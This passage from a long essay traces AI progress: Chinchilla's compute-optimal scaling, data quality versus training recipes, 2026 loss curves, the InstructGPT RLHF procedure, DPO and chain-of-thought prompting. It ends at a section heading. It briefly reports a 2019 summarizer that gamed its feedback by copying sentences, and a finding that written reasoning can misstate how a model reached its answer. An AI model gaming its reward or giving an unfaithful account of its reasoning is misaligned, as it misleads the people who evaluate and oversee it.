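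That small drop made a visible difference on the MMLU exam, where Chinchilla scored 67.5% to Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla also used about a quarter of the computation for each answer. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Hoffmann and colleagues also used a slightly different training algorithm, but the change in the ratio of model size to training data was by far the largest.

By this formula, a laboratory that kept enlarging Gopher by the 2020 advice would have needed about eight times the compute to match Chinchilla. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found errors in the formula's fitted constants, and with the corrected values the factor is about three. Gundlach and colleagues count the change from the 2020 advice to Chinchilla's as one of the two largest contributions to measured efficiency gains.

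### Does correcting a ratio count as an idea?

Chinchilla contained no new mechanism, and the mistake it corrected was mundane. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 result and traced the error to three details: the 2020 team had not counted the computation in the network's final layer, had raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of training for small models, and had not tuned the training algorithm separately for each model size. After correcting these details, Porian and colleagues got the same answer as Chinchilla.

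Researchers found the correction by studying scaling itself, with tools they already had, which is a fair point in favor of pure scaling. But a laboratory with more money that followed the same rule would have made the error worse. In 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia had already trained a model with 530 billion parameters on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter. To scale a recipe well, researchers also have to establish which parts to enlarge and by how much.

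In Kuhn's terms this is normal science, a better measurement within a shared framework. It was probably close to inevitable, since any lab that could spare the compute for a few hundred small training runs could have made it. It is better described as a discovery about the training recipe than as a new method. Still, its compute-equivalent gain was larger than that of many changes that introduced a new mechanism, including the four transformer refinements that Gundlach and colleagues put at a combined 1.33x.

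### How much came from better data?

Chinchilla also increased the demand for text. At its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 2.9 trillion parameters and 58 trillion tokens, thousands of times the text GPT-2 was trained on. Developers had to find more text and decide which of it was worth training on.

The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that forecasters were mislabelling improvements in data. They usually call any gains that growth in compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress". Millidge wanted to count data separately and thought it would account for much of those gains. One of his examples was Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025 that has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He attributed most of the difference to Qwen3's larger corpus, which includes large amounts of synthetic mathematics,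 code and exam-style questions.

Millidge compared the result to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores that some researchers attribute to schooling and familiarity with tests. On this account, models have improved partly because developers train them on material increasingly similar to the tasks that benchmarks measure. Llama 2 might still outperform newer models on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't cover them. He made exceptions for some advances, above all reinforcement learning for reasoning, though he thought that this too depended heavily on data. He proposed testing his claim by training models with old and new recipes on both old and new text, using the same amount of compute.

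Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment much like this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public corpus and a published model recipe, meaning the architecture, training algorithm and settings. The earliest recipe was GPT-2's and the latest was from Ai2's OLMo 2. The earliest corpus was OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens and imitates GPT-2's training text. The latest was Ultra-FineWeb, filtered from a broad web crawl using a classifier trained to predict which pages improve a model. They then trained models on combinations of these recipes and corpora, with compute budgets of up to 10^19 FLOP.

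They couldn't compare the models by loss, because a model tends to have lower loss on text similar to its own training text. Instead they used OLMES, which combines scores from ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. This measure is noisier, so they repeated runs from different random starting points. At the largest budget, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7. The two were largely independent, since adding a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the two gains multiply, the combined gain is about 44, or 1.9 times a year, with data contributing a factor of 1.5 and recipes 1.2.

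The result supports Millidge at the scale tested, but that scale is tiny. A budget of 10^19 FLOP is less than half of what the big translation transformer used in 2017, and about one thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's. Patel and Han give two reasons why larger models might show a different balance:

- *Recipes may matter more.* Many architectural and engineering changes exist to keep large runs from failing, as when memory runs out or the parameter updates become unstable. A small run never meets these problems, so it gives the solutions no credit.
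- *Filtering may matter less.* A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text. A large one can absorb more of it, and strict filtering would leave so little text that the model would have to read the same pages dozens of times, which works less well than a larger corpus of lower average quality. Developers also train frontier models on up to 100 times as much text as Chinchilla's ratio recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run, and this makes text scarcer still.

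The experiment has other limits. At Chinchilla's ratio, a 10^19 FLOP run needs only about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains, so the experiment mostly tests the quality of text and gives little evidence about the value of having more of it. The classifier used to select text for the 2025 corpus was trained to pick out text that raises model performance. If that performance was measured on benchmarks similar to those in OLMES, some of the factor of 12 is the Flynn effect that Millidge described. The 2019 recipe already used a transformer, so the 3.7 excludes the effect of switching from LSTMs.

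These gains don't fit clearly into either view. Better filtering takes more than scaling up, since someone has to invent and test each filter, but it rarely involves the sort of idea that proponents of the new-ideas view mean. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that much of this work consists of trying different data and seeing which model does better, which automated researchers could do. They did not study synthetic data. The largest uncertainty about future gains from better data is whether synthetic data can keep extending the supply of useful text.

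### GPT-4.5 and the belief that pretraining had run out

By late 2024 many people thought that larger pretraining runs had stopped paying off. In November, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a rival company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He had a commercial interest in that conclusion, since his company had much less money than its competitors. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay from the same period, attributed the shift in opinion partly to social pressure. More than two years had passed since GPT-4 finished training, one company's admission of trouble made it easier for others to admit theirs, and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, gave them something else to point to. The essay also stressed how little outsiders knew. For instance, they didn't know whether anyone had tried training on YouTube videos and not just their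 transcripts.

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with about ten times the compute of GPT-4, released it in February 2025, and announced within weeks that it would withdraw developers' access. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that OpenAI probably found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which he called "a big disaster" from the company's point of view. GPT-5 followed that summer with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had continued its earlier pattern of hundredfold increases, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP.

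Those hundredfold steps help explain the disappointment. Scaling laws depend on the logarithm of compute, so a tenfold increase counts for only half as much as a hundredfold one. GPT-4.5 also arrived after o1 had shown a cheaper way to improve at mathematics and coding. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, insisted at the time that "pre-training isn't dead", and loss data that OpenAI published in 2026 support him. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. The larger run had improved the base model, but buyers had been hoping for a model that was better at coding.

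### The loss curves of 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen in training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a probability of 37% on (geometric) average, compared with 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the later model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

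Most of the fall in loss since GPT-4 is recent. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training. Loss began falling again with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain's two-line fit showed it falling about seven times as steeply since early 2026 as before. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that their organisation, METR, which evaluates AI models, has since widened the estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

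The size of the break is uncertain for several reasons. OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but points out that OpenAI began dividing text into longer tokens with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so unless OpenAI corrected for the change, the newer models look worse than they should. That would make the flat years look too flat, though it couldn't produce the steep fall afterwards. The sample also consists only of code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, lists the share of code in the training mixture among the unglamorous choices that bring gains, and a larger share could lower this loss without improving the model as much elsewhere.

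Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its own curve on December 4. The author was Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. According to Techkoll, however, METR considers the change less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable.

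Loss and capability have also moved separately. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capability with almost no change in loss. The mismatch was reversed in 2026, when neither the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, nor METR's similar index showed a break to match OpenAI's. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so benchmark scores can rise while loss stays flat, and a drop in loss need not make scores rise faster.

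### Why did the loss fall faster?

One explanation is that OpenAI enlarged its training runs late. The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem with a base model code-named Spud in about March 2026, and then quickly used the compute it had accumulated. The timing fits, since Spud appeared close to METR's estimated break in February. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 also leave enough time for another very large run, which outsiders think takes three or four months.

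A rough calculation is consistent with a steady decline that stalled and then caught up. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the 2026 model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.15 in a little over three years, or somewhat less than 0.05 a year. That is about twice METR's rate for the slow years and less than a third of its rate for 2026.

Accumulated research is a second explanation, compatible with the first. When Spud was new, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as "maybe two years' worth of research that is coming to fruition", as quoted on the podcast CoRecursive. He was promoting a product, but the claim is plausible. A company that trains a new base model only occasionally will adopt many improvements at once, so its models' loss will fall in steps even if its researchers work at a constant pace. gw combines the two explanations and calls them the null hypothesis that any other account has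 to improve on.

The third possibility is that AI systems have sped up the research by writing code, running experiments and finding more efficient methods. If so, the loss could keep falling quickly or fall even faster. Pachocki thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and Lorica reads him as expecting AI to contribute to them. But that forecast places the main effect in the future, so it is weak evidence about what caused a break in February 2026.

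Anthropic's smoother curve also counts against AI assistance as the main cause. If coding agents were responsible for OpenAI's break, Anthropic should show a similar one, since it uses them heavily. METR's findings are closer to the smaller break we would expect if OpenAI was making up for a delay that Anthropic didn't have. nostalgebraist makes a related argument about capability scores in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. On the Epoch index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for Anthropic's acceleration, but nobody did for OpenAI's, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist suspects that both accelerations came from reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted at scale later than OpenAI.

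Delay and accumulated research therefore probably account for most of OpenAI's break, with some help from AI, though nobody has measured how much. The proportions matter to the dispute over scaling because a delayed increase in compute supports the pure-scaling view, while a backlog of better methods supports the new-ideas view. Raschka has asked for the same losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would help most. Larger runs explain the fall if the 2026 models lie on the line set by their predecessors, and better methods or better data explain it if they lie well below that line. The plot would not separate the work of human researchers from that of AI systems. Losses over the next year or two will be more informative about that, because a company that has caught up should slow down again.

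## Instruction tuning and RLHF, 2017 to 2022

GPT-3 could do many tasks if a user arranged the prompt well, but it often failed to follow plain instructions. When OpenAI's researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments instead. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 to carry out such requests. Given the same prompt, the resulting model, InstructGPT, began writing the story.

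### The InstructGPT procedure

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples and judge answers. The training had three steps:

1. *Demonstrations.* Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some of their own. The researchers trained GPT-3 to predict these answers token by token, as in pretraining.
2. *Reward model.* For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. From these pairs a second network, with 6 billion parameters, learned to give each answer a score, called its reward.
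3. *Reinforcement learning.* The model from step 1 wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that turns pairwise choices into scores. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

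P(A preferred) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The loss for a pair is −ln of the probability that the reward model assigned to the contractor's choice. Suppose A has a reward of 1.2 and B has 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of choosing A is σ(1), or 0.73. If the contractor chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the contractor chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training will move the two rewards closer together. No reward model could predict every choice, because the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

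In step 3, the model learns to maximize this quantity, averaged over prompts and over its own answers:

r(x, y) − β·ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives the answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under the model from step 1. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the step 1 model. If β is 0.1 and an answer has become 20 times as likely as it was, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.30. Without it, the model could learn to produce odd text that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in ordinary pretraining by adding γ·ln π(t) for passages t of GPT-3's original training text, where γ sets the weight of this term.

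### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Researchers had trained simple agents from human ratings and rankings since at least 2011. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues described their contribution as scaling this up to deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip. With between 30 minutes and five hours of this feedback, the agents learned most of the tasks without seeing the true score. About an hour was enough to teach a backflip, a task that is hard to write a scoring rule for by hand. A prototype with LSTM language models that same year did not look promising enough to scale up.

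Two years later, with a better language model to start from, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Its penalty for drifting from the original model came from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. With 5,000 comparisons, the model learned to continue stories in a vivid or cheerful style, and people preferred its vivid continuations to the untuned model's 86% of the time. Summarization went less well, and after 60,000 comparisons the models were "smart copiers" that mostly lifted whole sentences from the article. Contractors had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. They liked these summaries better than ones people had written, but no better than the article's first three sentences.

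In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used larger models to summarize Reddit posts and trained their contractors much more closely. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those written by the original posters 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size, trained only on examples, the figure was 43%. Part of the gain came from longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the feedback models' scores by about five points. A feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still, so the method also benefited from scale.

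Other groups were training models to follow instructions without using data on human preferences. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote more than 60 existing datasets as instructions and trained a 137-billion-parameter model, FLAN, on them. With no solved examples in either model's prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, even though it had not been trained on those types of task. Instruction tuning helped large models with unfamiliar tasks but made small ones worse at them. A month later, Sanh and colleagues published T0, which was built on the same idea.

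InstructGPT extended training on human feedback from one task at a time to whatever requests customers typed. In January 2022, OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models were the default in its API, the service through which developers use its models (*Aligning language models to follow instructions*, 2022). It released ChatGPT, a related model trained for conversation, on November 30.

### How large was the gain?

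InstructGPT's best-known result is that contractors preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3's developers trained both sizes on the same number of tokens, so the larger model used about 135 times as much pretraining compute. Measured by contractors' preferences, the compute-equivalent gain is roughly 100 or more.

When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to make it follow instructions, chosen through a contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good prompts. InstructGPT also won 73% of comparisons with the model from step 1, which had learned from demonstrations alone. Training on preferences therefore improved on training with demonstrations alone, which in turn improved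 on prompting.

The kind of training data mattered a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3 on about a million examples from the FLAN collection and another on about a million from T0. Both lost around 70% of comparisons with the version trained only on contractors' demonstrations. FLAN and T0 mostly contain tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification, while well over half of what customers wanted was open-ended writing or brainstorming.

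All this took little compute. Training the largest model took about 4 × 10^20 FLOP for the demonstrations and 5 × 10^21 for the reinforcement learning, or 0.1% and 1.6% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. These figures leave out the contractors' work.

### Did the tuning teach anything new?

In its 2022 announcement, OpenAI suggested that the procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining and so could teach the model little that was new. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis, under which a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment (training a model to behave as its users intend) teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a few good examples should be enough to align a model.

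LIMA is Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. Three-quarters came from forums and how-to sites, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. They used no reinforcement learning or preference data. On 300 test prompts, people judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. The figures were 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4.

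LIMA and DaVinci003 started from different base models, so LIMA's advantage in that comparison could come from LLaMA. A fairer comparison is with Alpaca, which Zhou and colleagues reproduced from the same LLaMA model using 52,000 examples. People preferred LIMA, so a small, careful selection beat a much larger collection. The researchers also had an advantage over OpenAI's team in 2020, because by 2023 people had seen what a good assistant's answer looked like.

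Results from prompting also support the hypothesis. Lin and colleagues designed URIAL, a prompt that uses a short explanation and some examples to get a base model to follow instructions without changing its parameters.

The mathematics of step 3 seems to point the same way. The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·e^(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best possible model therefore only reweights answers that the starting model could already give. But a reweighting can be drastic. With β at 0.1, an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's relative odds by e^10, or about 22,000. If the starting model gave a good answer once for every 10,000 bad ones, and the good answer scored one point higher, the ideal model would give it about two times in three. It is a matter of taste whether a model that was right once in 10,000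 tries already had the ability.

### Tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis

Much of the dispute depends on what "superficial" means. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, defined it as whatever a base model can learn by adjusting only its final layer, which turns internal vectors into token probabilities. They trained that layer to imitate the aligned version of the same model. The imitation was good enough for refusing unsafe requests and avoiding toxic language, but it fell short of the aligned model on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, and on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions.

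In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues see no reason to single out the final layer. They asked how much information someone must add to a model for it to reach a given score on a task. The addition could be a prompt, some training examples or a set of parameter changes. They measured the combined length, in bits, of the addition and the code that applies it. If the shortest successful addition is short, the model already contained most of the information the task requires.

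Some additions were very short. The 32-billion-parameter base model Olmo 3 answered fewer than 30% of the GSM8K problems correctly with a bare prompt. An addition of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) after compression raised its score to 72%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78%. The team found nothing that raised it much further, which fits an objection by Raghavendra and colleagues and by Nathan Lambert that a few examples seldom bring out a model's best performance.

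Results for a smaller model, SmolLM3, are less favorable to the hypothesis. Its base version reached at most 58% on GSM8K, and only with an addition of about 6 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the model, so the best method found amounted to replacing every parameter. After full post-training the model reached 83%, and additions larger than about a kilobyte made little difference.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes high scores possible and post-training makes them easy to reach. This is fair, with two qualifications. First, SmolLM3's post-training included training problems from the same benchmark and was meant to produce a reasoning model, which is more than OpenAI attempted in 2022. Second, their measure counts the length of what is added to the pretrained model but not the work of finding it, and even a short prompt may take months of research to discover.

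The hypothesis holds up well for the format and manners of an assistant. As a claim about everything post-training does, it is too strong.

### DPO and the preference data

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues showed how to train on preferences without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), follows from the exact solution above. Solving that equation for the reward gives

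r(x, y) = β·ln(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β·ln Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives, for a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B,

loss = −ln σ(β·ln(π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)) − β·ln(π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)))

A developer can minimize this by ordinary training on a fixed collection of pairs. A later method, KTO, simplified the data as well. It needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each answer instead of pairs, according to *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to new languages.

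DPO shows that PPO isn't necessary for learning from preferences. But it still relies on the idea behind RLHF, since it keeps the same model of human choice and the same penalty for drift, and reaches the same optimum by an easier method. Training on fixed data may also give worse results. When Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting judgements on the summarizer's latest output, contractors preferred the resulting model 71% of the time to one trained only on judgements of the original model's output. Fresh data made no difference for the simpler style tasks.

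Earlier results are better evidence that the data mattered most. The "smart copiers" of 2019 and the good summarizers of 2020 were trained with nearly the same algorithm. The main differences were that the 2020 models were larger and the contractors had learned to judge summaries as the researchers did. In the InstructGPT experiments, a model trained on thousands of suitable demonstrations did better than the same base model given the same kind of training on a million unsuitable examples.

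### Usefulness, adoption and capability

The InstructGPT results show that a model can become much more useful without becoming more capable. Contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the full-size GPT-3, but it was slightly less truthful on TruthfulQA than an untuned GPT-3 of its own size. The larger InstructGPT models were more truthful than untuned models of the same size. Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, and they recovered most but not all of the loss by mixing pretraining text into step 3.

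Prediction error was a poor guide to quality during tuning. Error on unseen demonstrations started to rise after one pass through the data, but people preferred the models after more passes. Zhou and colleagues saw the same thing with LIMA and had to choose the best version by hand.

People who call RLHF a breakthrough usually cite ChatGPT. According to an account on developer Simon Willison's blog (2023), OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it reached a million users within five days. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

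In the comments on his forum post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano and his critics argued about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT. One critic held that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano thought that training on good example dialogues would have had much the same effect. He cited two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with PPO. He considered the difference between them real but modest. Another commenter gave most of the credit to the free and convenient chat window.

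Neither side had a clean experiment. The two davinci models may also have differed in their training data. The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023, as a product without RLHF, but the claim that it lacked RLHF was an outsider's guess. The dates favour Christiano somewhat. InstructGPT models became the API's default ten months before ChatGPT, after more than a year in beta, and drew a far smaller response. But text-davinci-003 came out only days before ChatGPT, so the first PPO-trained model and the chat interface reached the public at almost the same time.

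The public response to ChatGPT's launch strongly suggests that people wanted an assistant, but it is weak evidence about which training method that assistant needed. OpenAI's employees, who knew the model best, expected a much smaller response.

### Applying the five tests

1. *Novelty: low by 2022.* OpenAI itself called RLHF an existing technique. The 2017 work had already scaled up an older idea, and the drift penalty was borrowed. What was new in InstructGPT was the range of requests it covered.

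2. *Size: very large for usefulness, none for loss.* A hundredfold gain in human preference is larger than the transformer's likely gain at 2017 budgets, but the two figures measure different things. Epoch AI notes that existing estimates of progress in training efficiency don't fully capture post-training, so RLHF hardly appears in them.

3. *Trend: a break in adoption only.* The number of users jumped. Pretraining loss did not move, and some benchmark scores fell.

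4. *Timing: instruction tuning was close to inevitable, RLHF less clearly so.* FLAN and T0 appeared a month apart. For RLHF, Böhm and colleagues trained a summarizer from human judgements at the same time as Ziegler's team, which suggests that the idea was in the air. But between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, by the critic's account, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built an RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. A delay of a year or two seems plausible, and simpler tuning could have filled much of the gap.

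5. *Possibility: partly.* A hundred times more pretraining compute did not make GPT-3 follow requests as well as a small tuned model, and a bigger predictor would still be a predictor. Prompting a strong base model gets some of the way, though, and 1,000 good examples get further. Some form of post-training was probably necessary for a product like ChatGPT, but reinforcement learning may not have been.

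## Chain-of-thought prompting, 2020 to 2022

Unlike RLHF, chain-of-thought at first needed no training. People found that GPT-3 solved arithmetic problems better when the prompt led it to write out its working before the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares two prompts that ask how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Both prompts begin with a solved problem about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. When the solved problem gives only its answer, 11, the model incorrectly answers 27 to the apple question. When it includes the working (2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

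### Why writing the steps helps

A transformer chooses each token in one pass through its layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so if its first token is the answer, it can do at most 96 layers of work in sequence, however many steps the question requires. Each token it writes then joins the input and enters at the first layer on the next pass. An answer that follows 20 written tokens can therefore depend on up to 21 × 96 = 2,016 layers in sequence. Each pass also takes about two operations per parameter, or 3.5 × 10^11 for GPT-3, so total computation grows with the number of tokens written.

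The written text also works as storage. After the model has written that 23 − 20 = 3, later passes can find the 3 through attention. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) used the same principle for long addition. To add 29 and 57, their model wrote that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and finally 86. They also expected that turning each result into a definite symbol would give small errors in the network's internal numbers less chance to build up.

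To test whether extra passes alone would help, Wei and colleagues prompted LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter Google model, to write a row of dots before its answer. It solved 6.4% of the school math problems in GSM8K, compared with 6.5% when it answered directly and 14.3% with written steps. Steps written after the answer didn't help either (6.1%). The dots were a weak substitute, since the model wrote only as many as there were characters in the equation and hadn't been trained to use them. But the result fits the explanation above, because a dot carries no intermediate result back to the first layer.

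A model may write more steps than it uses. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study of newer reasoning models in which removing half of the steps barely reduced performance. The text can also be an unreliable account of how the model reached its answer.

### Several independent discoveries

The idea of having a model write out its steps before answering is older than GPT-3. In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (Ling, Yogatama and colleagues) presented about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with written solutions. Standard LSTM systems trained to write a solution and then choose an answer got about 20% right, no better than guessing among five options, so writing out the steps was not enough by itself. The paper's own system, which could call operations such as multiplication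 while it wrote, reached 36.4%, mostly on problems that took one or two operations.

GPT-3 was a much stronger starting point than earlier models. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, an article on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, users discovered chain-of-thought prompting in July 2020. Some had early access to OpenAI's API, and others played AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. The model failed at most simple multiplication when they asked for the answer outright, but they could guide it through a problem by setting up a dialogue in which a character solved it step by step.

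An early forum post, *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, shows how laborious this was. Its writer got GPT-3 to add a list of numbers using two separate sessions, one to pick out the first item and one to keep a running total. The writer almost gave up several times, and the model still struggled with large sums. A reader who tried something similar got a confused answer. Such posts are good evidence of who did this first, but they contain no success rates.

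In late 2021, Nye and colleagues tested whether language models did better when they wrote out their working, which the researchers called a scratchpad. They trained models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters to add numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned to add and could extend the method to nine and ten digits, while models without one failed at every size. Given four solved examples in its prompt, a 137-billion-parameter model evaluated 20.1% of a set of polynomials correctly with written steps and 8.8% without. But the scratchpad lowered accuracy when the researchers had just 374 programming tasks to train on. A model that traced each program line by line predicted the output correctly 5% of the time, compared with 10% for a model that predicted it directly.

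In their January 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues credit Ling's and Nye's teams but not the game's players. Branwen complains in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* that researchers systematically misreport in their papers where ideas come from, though he has a stake in this case because his website publicized the players' discovery. Wei's team is at least as likely to have rediscovered the idea independently as to have taken it from the players. Teachers ask pupils to show their working, and GSM8K, released in 2021, came with worked solutions.

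### Results on GSM8K and MultiArith

For their main experiment, Wei and colleagues wrote solutions to eight arithmetic problems and put them in the prompt. They used the same eight for nearly every arithmetic benchmark and did not train any model. The comparison prompt contained problems with answers only. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an older and easier set of multi-step problems.

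| Model | Parameters | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, with steps | MultiArith, direct | MultiArith, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family | 1.3 billion | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 family | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3 family | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | 33.8 | 91.7 |
| PaLM (Google) | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | 7.3 | 73.7 |
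| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 94.7 |

The exact wording of the solutions mattered fairly little. Two other members of the team each wrote their own set, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K with these, compared with 14.3% with the original set.

Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the worked examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, then fed its text back with a second prompt asking for the answer. On MultiArith, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 then scored 78.7% instead of 17.7%, and its GSM8K score roughly quadrupled, from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight worked examples still did better, scoring 93.0% and 48.7%, but they had to suit the task. Worked examples from a multiple-choice test of common sense gave only 27.0% on MultiArith.

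The team compared 16 phrases on MultiArith. "Let's think" scored 57.5%, and an irrelevant remark about a good restaurant scored 17.5%, about the same as no phrase at all. "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" scored 72.2%, the most important result for the history because Reynolds and McDonell had published that prompt in 2021 without testing it systematically. A prompt that gave most of the gain had therefore been in print for over a year.

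### Why small models did not benefit

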